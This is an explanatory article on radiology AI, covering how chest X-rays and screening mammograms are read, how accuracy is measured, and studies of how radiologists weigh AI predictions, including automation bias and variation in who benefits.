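# Radiology AI working alone: when it outperforms AI-assisted radiologists, and the automatic reporting of normal scans

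## How scans are read and how readings are scored

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", as recorded by Gans, who was in the audience. The remark started a public dispute that continues. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

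Radiologists are doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images. Many companies now sell AI systems that estimate from the same images whether disease is present. Usually a radiologist sees the estimate and makes the decision. In some experiments, however, AI alone has outperformed radiologists who could see its output, and some systems issue final reports on clearly normal images without a radiologist looking at them. Most of the evidence concerns chest radiographs (ordinary chest X-rays) and screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms). Hospitals organise the reading of these two examinations quite differently.

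### Who reads the images

A treating doctor orders a chest X-ray, often with a note about the patient's symptoms. Usually one radiologist reads it, looking for anything from pneumonia to an enlarged heart, and writes a report. American hospitals routinely send images to companies whose radiologists read them remotely. The doctor's note can change the reading. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an opacity, a patch on the X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the likely explanation is pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI system in their experiment received only the image.

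Screening mammograms are taken of women without symptoms, the great majority of whom do not have cancer. The reader's main decision is whether to recall a woman for further tests. In the United States, one radiologist normally makes this decision. Double reading, in which two people read every mammogram, is not standard practice there, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but it is in Europe. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree. This recommendation is conditional and based on evidence of moderate certainty.

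*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. Two radiologists independently read four images, two of each breast. If either finds the case suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the case still seems suspicious after the conference, the programme recalls the woman for ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or other tests. The study covered 461,818 women, and radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Of these women, 54,337 had their cases discussed at a conference and 19,330 were recalled. Doctors recommended a biopsy for 4,824, and 2,881 were diagnosed with breast cancer.

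Other programmes vary the procedure. In southern Denmark, a third radiologist, usually a very experienced one, sees both earlier decisions and settles any disagreement. At some British centres, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and some centres send every suspected case to arbitration, not just the disagreements. Some British readers are radiographers, who normally take the images but have had extra training to read them. Imaging Technology News (2022) reported a study in which they performed as well as radiologists in key respects. The programme in Córdoba, Spain, has no consensus step and recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*.

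The second reader finds a modest number of additional cancers. In English data on 805,206 women, summarised by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the programme detected 7,055 cancers, of which 627 (about 9%) were flagged only by the second reader. These extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade. First readers recalled 4.76% of the women. Recalling every woman whom either reader found suspicious would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. Double reading with arbitration thus found more cancers than one reader would have and recalled fewer women, but it required at least two readings of each mammogram. This extra work is a large part of why programmes short of radiologists are interested in AI.

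### From a score to a decision

An AI system that reads images typically produces numbers. CheXpert, the research model that Agarwal and colleagues used, gives a probability for each of fourteen common chest findings. The mammography system of the Korean company Lunit gives each image a score from 0 to 100%. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues ran it on 249,402 Danish screening examinations and scored each examination by its highest-scoring image. Some other mammography systems grade examinations from 1 to 10. Such scores rank examinations by how suspicious they are, but they are not necessarily probabilities. Only 17.5% of the Danish examinations that scored above 79.75% belonged to women with cancer.

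Somebody therefore has to choose the operating point, the threshold score at which the output switches from one decision to another. With a lower threshold, the AI finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. Kühl and colleagues tried two thresholds. At 79.75%, the AI would have recalled 3.0% of the women and caught 1,292 of the 2,033 cancers. At 80.99%, it would have recalled 2.8% and caught 1,273.

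A threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system in the background at two London screening services, using a threshold they had chosen on older images. The AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The researchers changed the threshold after about two weeks.

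A system can also have two operating points. The system in the German study, made by Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left those in between untagged. Automatic reporting of normal scans uses a threshold at the low end of the scale.

### Four arrangements of radiologist and AI

Studies compare four arrangements. In the first, radiologists read scans without AI, singly or in pairs. In standalone AI, the system's output at a fixed operating point is the reading, with no human judgement involved. An AI-assisted reader is a radiologist who sees the output and then decides. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends this use in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), describing AI as an optional aid that the radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report. Delegation divides cases among AI, radiologists,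 and radiologists with AI, usually according to the AI's confidence score. A system that reports normal scans and leaves the rest to radiologists is a form of delegation.

Working programmes often combine these roles. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which AI determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram and also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. When AI replaces the second reader, it reads alone, but a person still looks at every mammogram. The comparison group matters as much as the AI's role, because a finding that AI matched "radiologists" may mean that it matched the first reader, when the programme relies on two readers and an arbitrator.

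### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 women, 65 have breast cancer. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, with the same sensitivity (73.8%) and specificity (98.5%) as the radiologists in MASAI's control group. They recall 48 of the 65 women with cancer and miss the other 17. They also recall 149 of the 9,935 women without cancer and correctly clear the other 9,786.

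| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the readers recall | 48 ÷ 65 | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the readers clear | 9,786 ÷ 9,935 | 98.5% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women whom the readers recall | (48 + 149) ÷ 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 examinations | 48 ÷ 10 | 4.8 per 1,000 |
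| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, per 1,000 examinations | 17 ÷ 10 | 1.7 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 48 ÷ 197 | 24.4% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared women who have no cancer | 9,786 ÷ 9,803 | 99.8% |

The table lists the 17 missed cancers as interval cancers because a screening programme finds out about a miss only when the disease becomes apparent later. Some interval cancers are visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram and others are not, but both kinds count as misses when sensitivity is calculated.

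The negative predictive value is high for almost any reader when few patients have the disease. If the radiologists had cleared all 10,000 women without looking at the images, they would have been right about 99.35% of them. A claim that more than 99% of an AI system's normal reports are correct therefore means little unless we know how common the disease was among the patients.

Detection rates also depend on who is screened. NHS England (2026) reported 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024/25, almost twice the figure in the table. English women are screened every three years, so cancers have more time to develop between screens than they do with the two-year interval common elsewhere in Europe. The higher rate therefore does not by itself show that scans are read more accurately in England.

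Radiologists also have operating points, though nobody sets them explicitly. American benchmarks that RSNA published for screening with tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered X-ray image of the breast, show a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%, with 8.3% of readings calling for further tests. Among the 10,000 imaginary women, readers with those figures would find about 57 of the 65 cancers, nine more than in the table, and would recall about 775 healthy women, compared with 149 in the table. The comparison is rough because the imaging technique differs, but the gap in false alarms is very large. Recall rates also depend on whether a woman has been screened before. In the English data in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, centres recalled 7.5% of women at their first screen and 3.0% at later ones.

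Sensitivity and specificity each describe a single operating point. To compare AI systems across all operating points, researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women wrongly recalled as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for one that scores at random. Pairing each of the 65 women with cancer with each of the 9,935 women without it gives 645,775 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which used Norwegian screening data, found an AUC of 0.928 with interval cancers included. In this example, that would correspond to about 599,000 correctly ordered pairs.

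The AUC averages over thresholds that no screening programme would use, including some that would call back half of all healthy women for more tests. Two systems with the same AUC can perform differently at the strict thresholds used in screening. Sensitivity and specificity at a clinic's own operating point are more informative for a decision about that clinic.

### The reference standard

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which 65 women have cancer. A study scores readings against its reference standard, the evidence it uses to decide who has cancer. In mammography, this usually combines biopsies after recall with a search of cancer registries for cases found later, and the length of follow-up can change the result greatly. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% for Google's system when they counted only cancers found at the screening itself, but 54.1% when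 they followed the women for 39 months. The longer follow-up added 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screening round to the original 876, and the system had flagged only about a quarter of the added ones. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods are therefore not comparable.

The main weakness of such standards is that doctors order follow-up tests mostly for patients whom a radiologist already suspects. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and economists call the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem. For example, an AI system run on old mammograms might flag a woman whom both radiologists cleared at the time, so she was never recalled or biopsied. If she has a tumour that causes symptoms before her next screen, the registry will list it as an interval cancer and the study will credit the AI with detecting it.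 If the tumour is found only after the follow-up period ends, the study will count the AI's flag as a false alarm. If a radiologist had flagged the same tumour, follow-up tests would have confirmed it. Eisemann and colleagues cite this uncertainty about cases flagged only by AI as a limitation of retrospective studies.

The Danish figures illustrate the size of the effect. Cancers found at screening are, by definition, those that the human readers caught between them. Lunit's system at the lower threshold had a sensitivity of 79.1% on these cancers, against 84.9% for the first reader, but 22.6% against 7.0% on interval cancers. Over all cancers the two had equal sensitivity, as Kühl and colleagues had intended when they set the threshold. A study that left out interval cancers would have found the same AI clearly worse than the radiologist. Registry follow-up corrects part of the bias, but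 it cannot replace biopsies that were never done.

Chest radiographs are harder to score because most findings have no definitive test. Short of surgery or an autopsy, only imaging can establish that a heart is enlarged. Agarwal and colleagues therefore gave five specialists in chest radiology the images and clinical histories of 324 patients and asked them to estimate the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present when the average estimate exceeded 50%. All the patients were assessed in the same way, whatever the original radiologist had suspected, which removes the selection bias. But accuracy then means agreement with the five specialists. If an AI system correctly detected something all five had overlooked, it would be scored as wrong, and an error it shared with them would go unnoticed. The US Food and Drug Administration frequently uses such panels to evaluate medical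 AI.

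## How radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford University's healthcare system. Seeing an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. In principle, a radiologist who sees the AI's output should be more accurate than either the AI or an unassisted radiologist, because radiologists have information that an AI system often lacks, such as the treating doctor's note.

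### The experiment

For some patients, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw the probabilities from the CheXpert research model, the clinical history (the doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (the kind of patch described earlier) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

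Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with AI to another without it would have required a very large and expensive sample, so the researchers had each participant read both with and without AI. Most participants, 159, read X-rays from 60 patients each, 15 under each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray changes when they see the AI's prediction.

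CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but no closer to the reference standard, which five specialists supplied. Without AI or the clinical history, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the standard (1 for present, 0 for absent) was 0.226. AI assistance widened the gap by 0.003, which is within the margin of error, and lengthened reading times by about 4%. The clinical history narrowed the gap by 0.009, or 4%, which was statistically significant.

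AI assistance looks slightly better on another measure. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same data for all fifteen findings that had AI predictions, and counted a reading as correct when the radiologist and the specialists both put the probability of the finding on the same side of 50%. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high because most of the findings are rare, so a radiologist who says "absent" is usually right.

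The average effect was near zero because gains and losses of similar size cancelled out. Assistance brought radiologists closer to the standard when CheXpert gave a probability below 20%, but took them further from it when the probability was in the middle of the range. Assistance also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened the readings of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

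Agarwal and colleagues also compared the assisted radiologists with the AI alone. Assistance helped radiologists when the AI's predicted probability was below 20%, but the AI's own prediction was still closer to the standard than theirs. Where the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist.

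The assisted radiologists could have done better with the information they had. When the researchers combined each radiologist's unassisted probability with CheXpert's in a simple statistical formula, the AUC rose to 0.88, which was higher than 86% of the radiologists achieved.

### Two mistakes

To explain these results, the researchers used a model of how people revise a probability. It works with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which says how many times more often that evidence appears when the finding is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model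 then attaches a weight to each part:

log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × log(odds from the reader's own information)

A reader who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, the reader gives the AI too much weight, which is automation bias.

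The other mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect, is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading. Both are based on the same image, so the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen, and treating it as independent counts some of the evidence twice. The correct likelihood ratio measures only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's reading.

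For example, a reader puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI then gives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 6. Much of this evidence overlaps with what the reader has already noticed, so the signal should multiply the reader's odds by only 2. The table shows the reader's final probability, assuming in every case that they give full weight to their own opinion (d = 1).

| How the reader treats the AI's signal | Odds | Probability |
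|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence, with full weight | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| As independent evidence, with half weight (b = 0.5) | 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61 | 38% |
| Counting only what it adds, with full weight (correct) | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Counting only what it adds, with half weight (b = 0.5) | 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35 | 26% |

A reader who allows for the overlap but gives the signal half weight moves from 20% to 26%, part of the way to the correct 33%. Whatever the threshold for recommending follow-up, this reader either keeps the original decision or switches to the one the correct probability supports. Automation neglect alone therefore wastes some of the AI's information but does not make decisions worse on average. The proof assumes that readers weigh their own information correctly.

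A reader who ignores the overlap can make a worse decision with AI than without it. In this example, if the threshold for follow-up is 35%, the correct decision is not to recommend it, and the reader would have made that decision alone. If the reader gives the AI's signal half weight, they reach 38% and recommend an unnecessary follow-up, so they overreact despite showing automation neglect. Automation bias can lead to a similar error. A reader who correctly sees that the signal adds a ratio of 2, but gives it double weight, reaches 50%, which is also above the threshold.

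Ignoring the overlap can even lead radiologists to change their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a patch of a kind to which the AI usually gives a probability of 80%, but this time the AI gives 40%. The specialists judged the two main findings present in about 15% of cases, so on its own a prediction of 40% is evidence that the finding is present. But 40% is unusually low for this kind of patch, so it should make the radiologist less confident. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own reading will become more confident instead. Consistent with this, when CheXpert's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although the researchers calculated that they should have lowered them.

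Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so their radiologists showed automation neglect. A version of the model in which the radiologists also ignored the overlap fitted the data much better than two versions in which they allowed for it. With these weights, the reader in the example would reach 32%, almost the correct answer, because underweighting the AI roughly offsets the double counting. Assistance can therefore help or harm, depending on the case.

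The researchers then sorted the readings by how the model predicts a radiologist who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI. In 25.1% of readings, such a radiologist would have moved in the right direction and not too far, and AI assistance narrowed the gap to the reference standard by 0.095. In 22.5%, the radiologist would have moved in the wrong direction, and the gap widened by 0.042. In the other 52.4%, the direction was right but the radiologist might have gone too far, and the gap widened by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes widened the gap by only about 0.002, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

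When CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists lowered their probabilities and became more accurate. This does not fit a simpler explanation the researchers also considered, that radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed finding.

The estimated weights are less certain than the experimental results because nobody can directly observe what a radiologist noticed in an image. The researchers inferred it from the probabilities that the same radiologist gave without AI, and used a machine-learning model to estimate what CheXpert added. If a radiologist noticed something that those probabilities don't reflect, the estimated overlap will be wrong. The researchers also preregistered the experiment but not this part of the analysis.

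The estimated size of the automation neglect also depends on assuming that the probabilities radiologists entered on the sliders were accurate. Some people who say 70% are right more often than that, and others less often. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. These weights are so close that there is little sign radiologists favoured their own opinion over the AI's. The version with double counting still fitted best, although all the versions fitted worse than before. The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is therefore stronger than the evidence that they undervalue AI.

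### Objections to the experiment

CheXpert is an academic model from 2019, not a commercial product, though Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles the commercial systems that followed. A more accurate system would probably make fewer uncertain predictions, which were the ones that did harm. But it would also be harder for an assisted radiologist to match, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. A system that could also use the clinical history would remove part of the radiologists' advantage.

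The participants showed little sign of confusion about the tool. Before starting, they received written instructions and a video, looked at fifty X-rays with CheXpert's predictions, and had to answer questions correctly. About 60% had used AI in radiology before. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought that the AI was inaccurate and 13% that it was unlikely to help in practice. Among 104 written comments about the tool, two showed confusion. Longer training might still have helped, as the researchers acknowledge. They also leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand what the AI's predictions mean. If the problem is misunderstanding, experience might correct it.

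The participants had little chance to gain such experience because they did not find out during the experiment whether they or the AI had been right. Radiologists in hospitals sometimes do find out. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that introduced a commercial AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on computed tomography (CT) scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

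So radiologists' habits do change with use, and the low weight given to AI in a short experiment may not last. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists learned that the flags were usually right or just became more deferential. Repeat scans do not settle this, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and a clot can dissolve under treatment in the meantime. A radiologist who comes to trust the AI more may also keep double counting, and giving the AI more weight could then make some decisions worse.

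Remote reading of old cases might also make people careless, since no patient depends on the result. Agarwal and colleagues note that many participants ordinarily read scans remotely. They compared the participants' readings with the original reports by Stanford's radiologists on the same patients, and found no difference in accuracy on the two main findings. A $120 bonus for accuracy, offered to a randomly chosen group, made no significant difference to performance, with or without AI.

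The most serious objection is that the AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on whose opinion counts as correct. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants as the reference standard instead of the five specialists, CheXpert fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd or the 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. It fell to the 61st when they kept the specialists but dropped the cases where the specialists' average was close to 50%. The participants' average is not obviously a better standard, since radiologists score better on it if they share the habits of other radiologists. Still, the claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists does not hold under every reasonable standard.

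The finding that assistance brought little or no benefit is more robust. When judged against the participants' average opinion, radiologists did worse with assistance, by 0.008 or 0.019. Assistance helped most when the standard was the specialists' average probability, not rounded to present or absent, narrowing the gap by 0.006, or about 3%.

### Following wrong advice

Some experiments on mammograms seem to show the opposite problem, too much trust in AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.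 Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they do not show that the radiologists gave the suggestions too much weight in the sense of the model above. Anyone who gives sensible weight to a mostly reliable adviser will do worse when the adviser is wrong. After ten correct suggestions, a reasonable person would expect errors to be rare, but 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The same radiologists also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they trusted the system too little on some mammograms and too much on others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect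 on clinical reasoning, cautions that the percentages do not carry over directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists safeguards that Dratsch proposed, including showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal's participants saw the AI's probabilities but still misused the uncertain ones.

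AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent experiment with a real commercial system. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze also made slightly fewer and shorter pauses on these images. The readers seem to have taken the absence of an AI mark to mean that there was no cancer.

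On the 14 healthy cases in which the AI had wrongly marked something, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. This may be because the system displayed a score with each mark, and a low score reassured readers who were already suspicious. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did with AI, which had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Both results come from a small set of images that the researchers deliberately chose to include many AI errors (28 out of 60). They show how readers respond to a particular kind of error, but not whether the system does more good than harm in a screening programme.

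Responses to wrong advice also varied in other experiments. In a Milan study summarised by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers the detection of bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans unremarkable without a false AI mark, but only 23.3% when the AI wrongly marked a bulge. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable in both cases.

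Readers may also be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw a first opinion that came either from AI or from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the correct decision were about twice as high if it had come from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

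In some experiments, AI assistance improved radiologists' overall performance. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Technology Networks reported that they were more accurate with AI, which drew their attention to suspicious areas. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised the accuracy of junior trainees from 75.8% to 78.9% and of senior trainees from 76.1% to 80.4%. The increase for fully qualified consultants, from 82.3% to 83.9%, was not statistically significant.

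### Other kinds of work

Readers assisted by AI can outperform unassisted readers and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people assisted by AI with both people alone and AI alone, across many kinds of work. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, some involving doctors and others involving students or paid online participants. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

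On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI 69%. People spotted fake reviews much more accurately with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

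Comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, is a demanding test, because that one may have done better partly by luck and nobody knows beforehand which it will be. This makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, especially in small experiments. The results also varied greatly between studies, so the averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular hospital. But the averages are consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that, at the AI's lowest probabilities, assistance improved the radiologists but they still did worse than the AI.

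In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the newer kind that produces text or images, with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second comparison draws on only the 171 of 1,955 results that included the AI's performance on its own. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

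In almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a prediction for the whole task and a person made the final decision, as an assisted radiologist does. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to the person. On average, these combinations did better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

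## Why AI help improves some radiologists and worsens others

Agarwal and colleagues found that AI assistance had an average effect near zero, but Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) concluded that it had helped some radiologists in the same experiment and harmed others. Their paper, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed the readings of 140 radiologists, covering 324 patients and fifteen findings. They also concluded that neither a radiologist's background nor their skill reliably predicted whether AI would help or harm them.

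### How much the effect varies

Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the average probability given by the five specialists, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If the specialists' average is 70, a radiologist who says 50 has an error of 20 points. If AI assistance moves that radiologist to 55, the error falls to 15 and the effect of assistance is +5. A negative effect means the radiologist did worse with AI.

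Averaged over all fifteen findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 points, the largest loss, to 1.440, the largest gain. These numbers are small partly because most of the findings are rare, and radiologists correctly give them probabilities close to zero with or without AI. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from −8.914 to 5.563 points. Their errors on that question without AI varied more, from 12.7 to 48.5 points, so accuracy depended more on which radiologist read the X-ray than on whether they had AI.

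Each radiologist read X-rays from only 60 patients, so some would seem to gain or lose purely by luck. The researchers therefore used a method called shrinkage, which moves every radiologist's estimate towards the group average and moves the least reliable estimates furthest:

shrunken effect = w × radiologist's measured effect + (1 − w) × group average, where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

σ is the standard deviation of the true effects across radiologists, and s is the standard error of one radiologist's measured effect. Suppose the group average is 0 and σ is 1 point. A radiologist with a measured effect of +4 and a standard error of 2 has a weight w of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, so the estimate shrinks to +0.8. With a standard error of 0.5, the estimate would shrink only to +3.2.

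To estimate σ², the researchers took the variance of the measured effects and subtracted the part that sampling error would produce. If sampling error explained all the differences, σ² would be zero and every radiologist would receive the same estimate. The ranges above show the differences that remained after shrinkage.

The researchers also took the 136 radiologists who had completed a survey and ranked them by their shrunken effects. The top half gained 0.47 points on average and the bottom half lost 0.36, so the overall average was close to zero. Sorting people by their results always produces a gap, so this gap mainly shows how well a perfect predictor could have separated those who gained from those who lost. The pattern also depended on the finding. With AI, both halves did worse on fluid in the lungs (oedema) and better on abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

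With AI, radiologists generally detected more of what the specialists saw, but some also raised more false alarms. Averaged across findings, the change in sensitivity ranged from +1.9 to +11.8 percentage points, and the change in specificity from −4.0 to +3.1.

### Experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI

A hospital that wanted to give AI only to the radiologists who would benefit might choose them by years of experience, specialist training or previous use of AI. The supplement to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* gives the average effect for radiologists grouped by each of these factors.

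| Group | Radiologists | Average effect in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 years' experience | 68 | +0.20 (−0.21 to 0.62) |
| More than 6 years' experience | 68 | 0.00 (−0.27 to 0.26) |
| Not specialised in chest imaging | 101 | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.35) |
| Specialised in chest imaging | 35 | +0.12 (−0.27 to 0.51) |
| No experience with AI tools | 63 | −0.06 (−0.56 to 0.45) |
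| Experience with AI tools | 73 | +0.14 (−0.11 to 0.38) |

None of the differences between paired groups is statistically significant. The intervals are wide enough that a modest link is still possible, but the largest difference, about 0.2 points, is only a quarter of the gap between the top and bottom halves.

Combining the three characteristics did not help predict which radiologists would benefit more from AI. The researchers fitted a formula to half of the radiologists, used it to predict the effect for the other half, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists for whom the formula predicted a larger benefit gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09.

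### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

Radiologists who make more errors might benefit most from AI because they have more room to improve. But a common way of testing this idea can appear to confirm it even when it is false.

Suppose four radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points, and AI has no effect on any of them. Each reads two batches of X-rays without AI, and luck makes the error on each batch either 12 or 8. With AI, each has an error of 10.

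| Radiologist | Batch 1, without AI | Batch 2, without AI | With AI | Gain measured from batch 1 | Gain measured from batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 10 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 10 | +2 | −2 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 10 | −2 | +2 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

A researcher who used only batch 1 would classify A and B as weak readers and find that AI improved both by 2 points, while C and D got worse by 2. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Split sampling avoids this by using different cases to measure skill and improvement. If the researcher identifies the weak readers from batch 1 but measures the gain from batch 2, neither pair gains anything on average.

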